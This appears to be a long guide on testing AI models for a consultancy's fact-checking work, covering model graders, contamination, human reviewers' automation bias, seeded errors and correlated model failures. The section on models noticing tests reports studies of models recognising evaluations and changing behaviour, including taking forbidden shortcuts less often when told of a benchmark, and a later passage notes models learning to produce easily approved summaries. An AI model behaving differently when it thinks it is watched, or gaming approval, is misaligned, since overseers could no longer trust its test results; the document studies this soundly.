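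Automatic similarity scores such as BLEU and ROUGE can rate a wrong answer above a correct one, because they measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "The supply contract ends on 31 March 2028." An answer that gives 2031 but is otherwise identical shares seven of its eight words with the reference. "It runs until the end of March 2028" is correct but shares only three. For dates and sums, a program that extracts the value and compares it with the answer key is simpler and more accurate.

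### Models as graders

Longer answers need a grader that can read them, and a language model is cheaper than an expert. Several studies from 2026 find that good model graders agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models and three experts judged whether financial reports met particular criteria. Across 4,052 judgements, a model and an expert agreed about 85% of the time on average, and two experts about 81%.

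In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had the small model GPT-5.4 mini grade solutions to German law cases on ten criteria, with an expert's solution for reference. Three people also graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. The model's grades correlated with theirs at 0.76, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two model graders from different providers also met a statistical standard for replacing a single human reviewer. That result is for solutions written by people, but a team testing a model needs grades for the model's own work.

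Matching the experts is a low standard when the experts disagree. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 people graded the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas correlated at 0.59 with experts' scores, while the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other. The model fell short only in judging whether an idea was sound, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least.

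Some of these comparisons are also small. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a model grader matched 68% of individual expert judgements, while experts matched each other 58% of the time. But the 50 judgements covered only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the grader ran from 54% to 80%, so the grader may have matched experts no more often than they matched each other.

The choice of question matters more than the choice of grader. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five model graders with three people. On questions with checkable answers, the models agreed with people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other. On two more subjective sets of criteria, the figures were only 58% and 66%, even though the models agreed well with each other. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that cheap models graded exam answers much as expensive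 ones did if they had a marking guide, and that the official answer was by far the most important part of the guide. Without a guide, scores rose and the graders agreed less with each other.

A client team can therefore use a model to grade most claims, if each has a clear answer in the key. It should prefer a grader from a different developer, because *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that models favour text they generated. According to the same review, a grader's scores can be highly repeatable but correlate only weakly with people's. When several graders disagree, a person should decide. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three models disagreed on 616 items, and the experts also disagreed on 60% of those.

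A person without the relevant expertise may grade no better than a model. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two model graders agreed with experts more closely than crowd workers did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries.

The team most needs to know what share of severe errors the grader finds, and none of these averages provides that figure. The analyst can measure it by giving the grader answers known to be wrong. If the grader catches 80% of them and then finds no severe errors in a test of 150 independent claims, the upper limit on the error rate is about 2.5% instead of 2%.

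### Why scores from elsewhere transfer poorly

Public benchmarks are useful for choosing which models to test, but much less useful for predicting how often a model will get this team's contract dates wrong. One reason is that a model may have seen a published test's questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Old client reports can have the same problem if their conclusions later became public. An agent with web access might also find those conclusions online, for example in a press release announcing a deal, so the team should switch off the search tool or limit it to pages published before the report's date.

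Even without contamination, small differences in the test material can change the result. Nagl and colleagues tested the same models on 15 newly written law cases and on up to 581 cases from a student law journal, using the same grading scale and model grader.

| Model | Passed, new cases (%) | Passed, journal cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 46 |
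| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87 | 26 |

Contamination can't explain the lower scores on the published cases, because it would have raised them. The journal cases cover a wider range of difficulty, including some from state examinations, and 15 cases are too few for a precise estimate. A firm that tested only on the new cases would have thought Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

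Everyday office data is also messier than most test data. Husain (2026), in *Evals for Data Agents*, notes that good benchmarks for ordinary business questions are scarce, and describes one that tries to reproduce this messiness. It spreads the data for each task across at least two databases, with inconsistent identifiers and key values embedded in free text. A consultancy's records can have similar problems, such as one supplier listed under three different names.

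OpenAI's replay experiments give a rough measure of how much a team gains by using its own recent work. The company tried to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. Predictions based on its own recent conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, while those based on a public collection of conversations were off by a factor of 2.44. Much of the error, especially in the worst predictions, came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. The client team should therefore test the model with the same file access, instructions and software it will have at work.

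A short trial can also mislead by leaving out the later steps of a long job, as the DELEGATE-52 results showed. If a live report takes the agent 80 steps, some of the test reports should too.

### When a model notices the test

A model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, ran a safety test on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the model acted on the possibility.

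Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three major developers did best. The wording of the question also mattered. On office tasks from GDPval, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but identified about nine in ten when asked about the exchange's origin.

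The effect on behaviour can go in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Just telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised or lowered its score, and telling it a false purpose had the opposite effect.

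In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking forbidden shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

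Developers' reports don't show how much awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema quotes Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, and criticises the company for saying little about how the model's behaviour changed.

For a team checking contract dates, the most likely harm comes from a model being more careful in the test than at work. The best protection is to make the test look like real work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of tasks in some traditional benchmarks. The client team gets a similar benefit from running the model alongside live reports. When testing on old files, the team should keep the original names and requests, and avoid folders called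 "test" or instructions that mention a score.

### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular model, set of tools and type of work. Any of these can change, and a provider can update a model without changing its name. The newer version may be worse. When OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

| Change | What to test again |
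|---|---|
| New model or provider update | The full set of old items, then a short run alongside live work |
| New instructions, tools or file access | Items that use the changed part, and all the severe-error cases |
| New type of document, such as scans or a foreign language | New items of that type |
| Higher delegation level | A live run in which the agent prepares actions but cannot carry them out |
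| New model grader | The old outputs, graded again so that the scores are comparable |
| An escaped error | A new targeted case based on the error |

The team should record the exact model version with each result and, where the provider allows it, keep using that version until the next one has passed the test. To catch unannounced updates, the analyst can rerun the same 20 items every month and look into any answer that changes. A model's answers vary between runs, so one changed answer may be due to chance. Repeating the item a few times will help show whether it is.

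A test becomes less informative with repeated use. If the analyst keeps rewriting the instructions until the model gets all 20 items right, the instructions may work only for those items. The analyst can avoid this by keeping some items back and using them only for the final decision.

### What a small team can afford

A team of three may have little time for testing, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends starting small, with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. It warns that teams without tests tend to discover problems only in live use, where fixing one failure creates others.

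For the client team, a minimum version of the test could cover one task, extracting facts from source documents. The analyst takes five important claims from each of 30 past reports and traces all 150 to their sources. At six minutes per claim, this takes 15 hours. Preparing 20 difficult cases takes another two hours, and comparing the model's 170 answers with the key takes about three. At £100 an hour, the 20 hours cost £2,000, which is 1% of what one wrong contract date could cost the client.

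A team can also hire outside experts, sometimes cheaply. *LexRubric* (2026) reports that legal experts graded models' work on 50 test items, using a marking guide, for about $1.50 per item per expert, or about $221 in total. A consultancy would probably pay more, because its reports take longer to read and its files are confidential.

Even three hours of work can rule out a bad model. If the model gets 10% of claims wrong, a sample of 30 claims from 30 different reports has a 96% chance of containing at least one error. Finding no errors is much less informative, because the error rate could still be about 10%. A clean result would justify trying the model at "draft for review", with the analyst tracing every claim.

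That checking can then serve as the larger test. If the analyst records each error and its type while reviewing live drafts, the team will have results for 2,000 claims after a month with almost no extra work. The error count will be too low because it leaves out every error the analyst missed.

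## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

To estimate how many errors remain after the analyst's review, the team needs to know how well people review a model's work. It also needs to know whether a reviewer improves the result, because in some experiments the model did better alone.

### Does a person with a model beat either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents found the papers, extracted the results, and will add new studies as they appear. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If analysts working alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and analysts with a model average 65.3, g is 0.53.

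Across 1,955 comparisons, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better on average than people without it, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.45 to 0.61 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Both results can be true. If the model in the example averages 70 points by itself, a g of −0.35 means analysts with the model average 66.5, which is better than analysts alone but worse than the model alone.

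The same researchers published an earlier meta-analysis in 2024, mostly of older, non-generative systems. It found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern does not depend on one generation of AI. The differences between their results are too small to show that collaboration has become less effective.

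People gained a lot from AI when the AI alone was better than they were, but not when they were better than the AI. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the client team, the model could find every clause about the contract's length, and the analyst could decide which one is in force. However, Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages poorly predict how any one team will do.

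In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than physicians who used it.

A reviewer can make a good draft worse by changing claims that were right. Of the client team's 2,000 claims a month, 40 are wrong. If the analyst corrects 30 of those but also wrongly changes 1% of the 1,960 right ones, the review adds about 20 new errors. If a better model made only four errors a month, the analyst could remove at most four but would still add about 20 at the same rate. The analyst should therefore change a claim only after finding a source that contradicts it.

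### Two rates of appropriate reliance

A single accuracy figure does not show whether people accept good advice, reject bad advice or do both. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the two separately. Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt correct advice when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who accepted all advice would score 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance.

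In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering a question alone, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. They adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

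Although the two rates were almost equal, the physicians gained far more right answers than they lost because they had 171 chances to benefit from good advice and only 48 chances to be misled. If those numbers were reversed, the same rates would lead them to gain about 31 right answers and lose about 60. A team whose analysts are better than the model at a task could therefore lose accuracy by consulting it, even if they judge its advice as well as these physicians did.

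### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The physicians' reliance depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| What the physician did | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

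Citations were useful overall. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when a majority did not. But when CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that concern the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer. The same could happen with the supply contract if the model supported the 2031 date by citing a clause that lets the client's target extend the contract to that year. The clause comes from the right contract and contains the year in the draft, but it does not show that the target used the option.

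These percentages are imprecise because they rest on few cases. The 95% interval for the 34.8% figure runs from about 17% to 53%. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so questions with convincing citations may have been harder in other ways. And because nobody answered the questions twice without CORA, some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions.

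CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an older model that a clinic could run on its own computers. When the researchers ran CORA with GPT-5, it answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. A stronger model would give wrong advice less often, but the study does not show whether physicians would be better at resisting the wrong advice it still gave.

### Why reviewers miss silent errors

Wrong work can also look finished when it contains no citations. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent wrote two correct programs, two with silent defects and two with visible failures. The programs with visible failures failed an automatic check and came with a comment explaining the problem. Those with silent defects passed the check, but the instructions had warned participants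 that it covered only basic functions.

Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high on the tasks where they missed the defect as on those where they repaired it, so a partner learns little by asking whether the analyst is sure.

Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks they went beyond the required check, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's charges. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

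In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. They failed to recognise the defect in five of these tasks, and in another four they recognised it but did not repair it.

Rereading the sentence about 2031, like rerunning the supplied example, won't help the analyst find an error. A useful check has to give a different result if the date is wrong, as searching the supplier's folder for the signed contract and every amendment would.

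Skill and time were both linked to success. Beginners repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself, so the comparison does not show that reading for five more minutes would help someone find the error.

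A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure. When a correct program came between the failure and the defect, they repaired 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and the repair rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% average doesn't predict how many wrong dates an analyst would catch. But it shows that people can be busy and confident and still miss most of the errors.

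### Training and experience

Learning about a model's weaknesses does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

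Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three would have averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

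The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped. Half the cases also contained an error, which is far more than a team should accept from a model it has tested.

Professional experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

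People followed faulty automated aids long before language models existed. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 among students who had no aid. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

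The aid still raised overall performance from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. A client team could likewise have fewer errors in total but a higher chance of missing any error the model makes.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

People tend to anchor on the first answer they see, so an obvious remedy is to make them decide on their own answer before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other wrote down their own answers before seeing it. Both groups then received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

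Physicians who decided first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterward. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not help in this trial, but the trial was a poor test of whether doing so protects people from bad advice. The AI's advice was mostly good, and nobody planted errors in it, so physicians who anchored on it would usually have been right.

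In the trial, the AI also anchored on physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of cases where the physician went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A team that wants a second opinion from a model should therefore not show it the analyst's answer.

The analyst could look up a few important facts, such as the contract's end date, and write them down before opening the model's draft. Comparing the date with the draft then takes a few seconds, and the wrong year is easy to notice. Doing this for every claim would mean writing the report twice, which would remove the benefit of using a model.

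The team can also decide on methods in advance. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a social science workflow in which researchers approve key decisions before they see the results those decisions produce. Similarly, the partner could choose which year's accounts to use before the model calculates a valuation, so that an attractive valuation cannot influence the choice. The paper does not measure how carefully people used these checkpoints, so it provides evidence about the whole workflow, not about the reviewers.

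### Checking the source and showing the evidence

Checking against the source works only if the reviewer looks for the right thing. The physicians in the CORA study could see the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted, but still abandoned correct answers. To check the contract date, the analyst has to find out whether the clause is still in force, which the page the model cites may not show.

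Reviewers work faster when evidence appears beside each claim, but experiments have found mixed results on how explanations affect reliance. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains in studies where the AI explained its answer. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best when a model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

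The most useful evidence probably lets the analyst disprove a claim quickly. The draft could show the exact wording, the page, the date of the document and a list of later documents about the same contract beside each contract date, so that an amendment would be hard to overlook. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should also flag weak search results and indicate whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject, but they did not test either idea.

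Some direct evidence supports putting warnings on individual answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. In three of the cases, the model's recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the group saw both signals, the trial cannot show which one helped. A green light on a wrong answer could also do harm, much as a convincing citation did in the CORA study.

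### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

Without a full second check, the team cannot tell from ordinary work how many errors the analyst misses. A colleague can estimate this by seeding the drafts with errors, changing a few dates, sums and quotations and keeping a list. After the analyst's review, the colleague counts how many seeded errors remain and corrects them before the partner signs.

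Suppose the analyst finds 15 of 20 seeded errors in a month, a detection rate of 75%, and also finds 30 real errors. If the seeded errors were as hard to find as the real ones, the drafts contained about 40 real errors and ten remain:

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

With only 20 seeded errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 53% and 89%, so about four to 27 real errors could remain in the drafts. After five months at the same rate, the analyst would have found 75 of 100 seeded errors, and the range for the detection rate would narrow to 66% to 82%.

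In a small sample, real errors alone would give an even less stable detection rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a random sample of 100 items with only two defects, where missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The seeded errors have to resemble those the model makes. A misspelled company name would be too easy to catch, so a better example is the date of a superseded contract, with a citation to a real page. *Looks Fine to Me* found repair rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the team should also report a detection rate for each type of error.

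Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors to detect when a reviewer is tired, and suggest responding to misses with a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse them to judge performance. Reviewers might also learn to hunt for planted errors and neglect other kinds.

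Seeded errors could also make the analyst distrust the model more than its own errors warrant. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error and 21 cents after seeing five. To keep the analyst's expectations realistic, the colleague can reveal the seeded errors after each review and report the model's own errors separately.

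### Accountability for accuracy

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result, as Bovens suggests, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary for business leaders, mentions the same effect and says that AI proficiency, by contrast, does not reliably reduce the bias.

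*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

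Results with professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also feel accountable already, in which case a researcher's instruction would add little.

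The client team therefore shouldn't expect much from a reminder that the analyst is accountable. What the partner measures may matter more. If the partner praises the analyst for clearing 40 reports on time and never asks how the analyst checked them, the analyst has a reason to hurry. The partner could instead pick three claims from each report and ask the analyst to show the source for each. The partner can at least make sure the analyst has enough time to check, though whether it is fair to blame an analyst who had too little is a separate question.

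### A review budget of 100 hours a month

The earlier estimate of 200 hours of checking a month assumed six minutes per claim. If the draft shows the exact wording and page beside each claim, the analyst might need only three minutes on average:

2,000 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

Writing 40 reports by hand takes 480 hours, at 12 hours each. With the model, instructions and corrections take 60 hours and checking takes 100, so the team saves 320 hours. Checking takes two and a half hours per report, so the team would save nothing if the model saved only that much time before checking. Checking 50 claims may not be worthwhile for a short report that the analyst can write in three hours.

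Checking is hard to do well even when the team has enough hours for it. It now makes up 100 of the remaining 160 hours, so one person doing all of it would spend five hours of every working day tracing claims, most of which are right. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that the checker's attention would suffer long before the five hours were up. The team could share the checking among several analysts and alternate it with writing.

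The team could also spend more time on the claims that matter most. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong in each of the groups below, a three-minute check finds 75% of errors, and a ten-minute check finds 90%.

| Type of claim | Claims a month | Errors in drafts | Errors left after 3 minutes on every claim | Review by risk | Errors left after review by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could change the client's decision | 200 | 4 | 1 | 10 minutes each, with a search for amendments | 0.4 |
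| Supports the argument | 600 | 12 | 3 | 3 minutes each | 3 |
| Background | 1,200 | 24 | 6 | 3 minutes each for a random tenth | 22.2 |

Review by risk takes about 69 hours instead of 100. It leaves about 26 errors a month instead of 10, but fewer of the errors that could change the client's decision. If errors cost an average of £20,000 each in the top group, £1,000 in the middle group and £50 in the background group, the expected loss falls from about £23,000 a month to about £12,000. The team could use some of the 31 hours it saves to check more background claims, especially if clients would lose confidence in a report with several small errors.

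The method depends on sorting the claims correctly. If a quarter of the most important claims end up in the background group, about 1.2 of their errors remain each month, which is worse than spending three minutes on everything. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, also argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are.

The analyst should therefore list the decisive facts from the client's request before reading the draft, rather than rely on the model to rank its own claims. If the analyst finds an important claim in the random tenth of background claims, or more errors than usual, the team can also check the rest.

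Tracing claims cannot reveal a fact that the draft leaves out. If the draft omits the supplier's right to leave the contract early, the analyst could verify all 50 claims and still miss the problem. The list of decisive facts helps with this too, because the analyst can check the draft for each item.

### When agents work faster than reviewers

If agents drafted 400 reports a month instead of 40, checking every claim at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Reviewing the agents' intermediate steps, at 80 steps per report and one minute per step, would take more than 500 additional hours.

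Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents already produce plans, actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users have to approve so many requests that they stop paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Over time, users also lose the skills they need to judge the work. If a developer then treats quick approvals as evidence of success and trains on them, the model may learn to produce summaries that are easy to approve instead of correct work.

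The paper recommends several changes. Agents should finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, and should need explicit permission before consequential steps. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. The paper draws on research into automation and human attention, but it is a position paper and does not test the changes in combination.

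One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. *Looks Fine to Me* gives the objection some support. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, they repaired 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. But when they missed one, they were about as confident as before.

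Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records are necessary. Unlike those who expect these to solve the problem, they point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface makes a tired reviewer more attentive. The CORA study supports their view, since the evidence shown on screen sometimes misled its physicians.

A more radical objection is that better-aligned models will make human review unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this and that current rules still require oversight. The objection is stronger for narrow tasks than for agents in general. If a model extracts dates better than the analyst does, the analyst's routine changes may already make the results worse, as the negative g in *AutoAnalysis* suggests. The team could then check a random sample and look closely only at the dates that matter most. But an agent that can email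 clients still needs someone to approve each message.

Teams also have little evidence on which review rules work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of code changes written by AI, notes that few studies examine how reviewers turn their concerns into decisions and team rules. Jarmak points out that in large software organisations, reviewers were scarce even before agents began writing code. Since nobody there can inspect the whole system, reviewers depend on whatever evidence the system records.

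Automatic checks can take over some of the review work, but a team doesn't have to release everything an agent produces just because the agent is fast. The client team can have the agent start only as many drafts as the team's reviewers can finish checking. With 100 review hours a month and the risk-based method above, that would be about 57 reports, even if the agent could write 400.

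## Automatic checks, second models and limits on damage

Automatic checks can find some errors before the analyst opens a draft, and they take far less work than 100 hours of review a month. They are more useful if they find errors that the other checks would miss. The team can reduce the damage from errors that get past every check by restricting what an agent can send, change or delete.

### What a second check adds

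Of the 2,000 claims in a month's drafts, 2% are wrong, which makes 40. If one automatic check finds 60% of them, 16 remain. If a second check finds 70% of those 16, about five remain:

2,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.70) = 4.8

This assumes that the second check catches the same share of the errors the first one missed as it does of errors in general. It often catches a smaller share, because errors that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the next. If the second check finds only 30% of the 16, about 11 remain, more than twice as many as under that assumption.

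A team that measures each check separately will not notice the problem. Suppose a colleague plants 100 errors in old reports and runs both checks on all of them:

| | Second check finds it | Second check misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check finds it | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| First check misses it | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The second check finds 70 of the 100 errors, but the first check had found 58 of those 70. Both checks miss 28 errors, whereas two independent checks with the same detection rates would both miss only 12. The team should therefore run all its checks on the same seeded errors and count the errors that every check misses.

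### Five kinds of check

Two checks are more likely to miss the same errors if they rely on the same model or the same information. The table starts with the checks that have the least in common with the model that wrote the draft.

| Check | What it shares with the drafting model | What it could do about the 2031 date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or test | Nothing, unless the model supplied its data | Compare the date with the team's own list of contract dates |
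| Lookup in the source | The choice of source, if it follows the model's citation | Open the signed contract and search for amendments |
| Different model | The documents, and probably much of the training text | Read the contract and extract the date again |
| Another copy of the model | All the training, and the documents | Extract the date again in a new session |
| The model checking itself | All of this, plus its earlier conclusions | Reread the draft, or reopen the contract |

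A fixed rule is a test that a program applies in the same way every time. The program can confirm that a table's rows add up to its total, that every figure has a citation and that no other client's name appears in the report. It can also compare each contract date with a list of expected dates. But if the drafting model filled in that list, the program is only comparing the model's output with itself, and it won't catch an error if the model put the same wrong date in both places.

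A lookup can catch invented sources by checking whether the cited document exists and whether the quoted words appear on the cited page. It can't determine whether the clause on that page is still in force, but the team may give that job to a second model.

### Copies of a model fail together

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often copies of a model make the same mistake. They used Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints. Each simulated player followed one of two conventions for hints, and the models had to infer which one from the opening rounds. The table covers only players about whom the models had some evidence.

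| Readers | One reader wrong (%) | All three wrong (%) | All three wrong if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32 | 15.8 | 3.4 |
| Three copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 9.0 | 0.15 |
| Three different Claude models | 17 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, a single copy's error rate fell by about two-thirds, but the rate at which all three copies failed fell by less than half. By Beaumaster and Schrater's measure, three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to only 1.11 independent readers. When one copy misread a player, three other copies all did the same 78% of the time.

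As a simplified example, suppose every copy of a model gets the same 8% of cases wrong, and each copy also makes random errors on 3.5% of the rest. One copy is then wrong about 11% of the time. Three copies almost never make a random error on the same case, but all three are still wrong on the shared 8%. A better model may make fewer random errors and still get all of those shared cases wrong.

Running Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting didn't help either. It used 13 times as many tokens per answer and was no more accurate. Mixing Claude models helped a little. The mixed models failed together less often than copies of Opus 5.5, even though they were less accurate individually.

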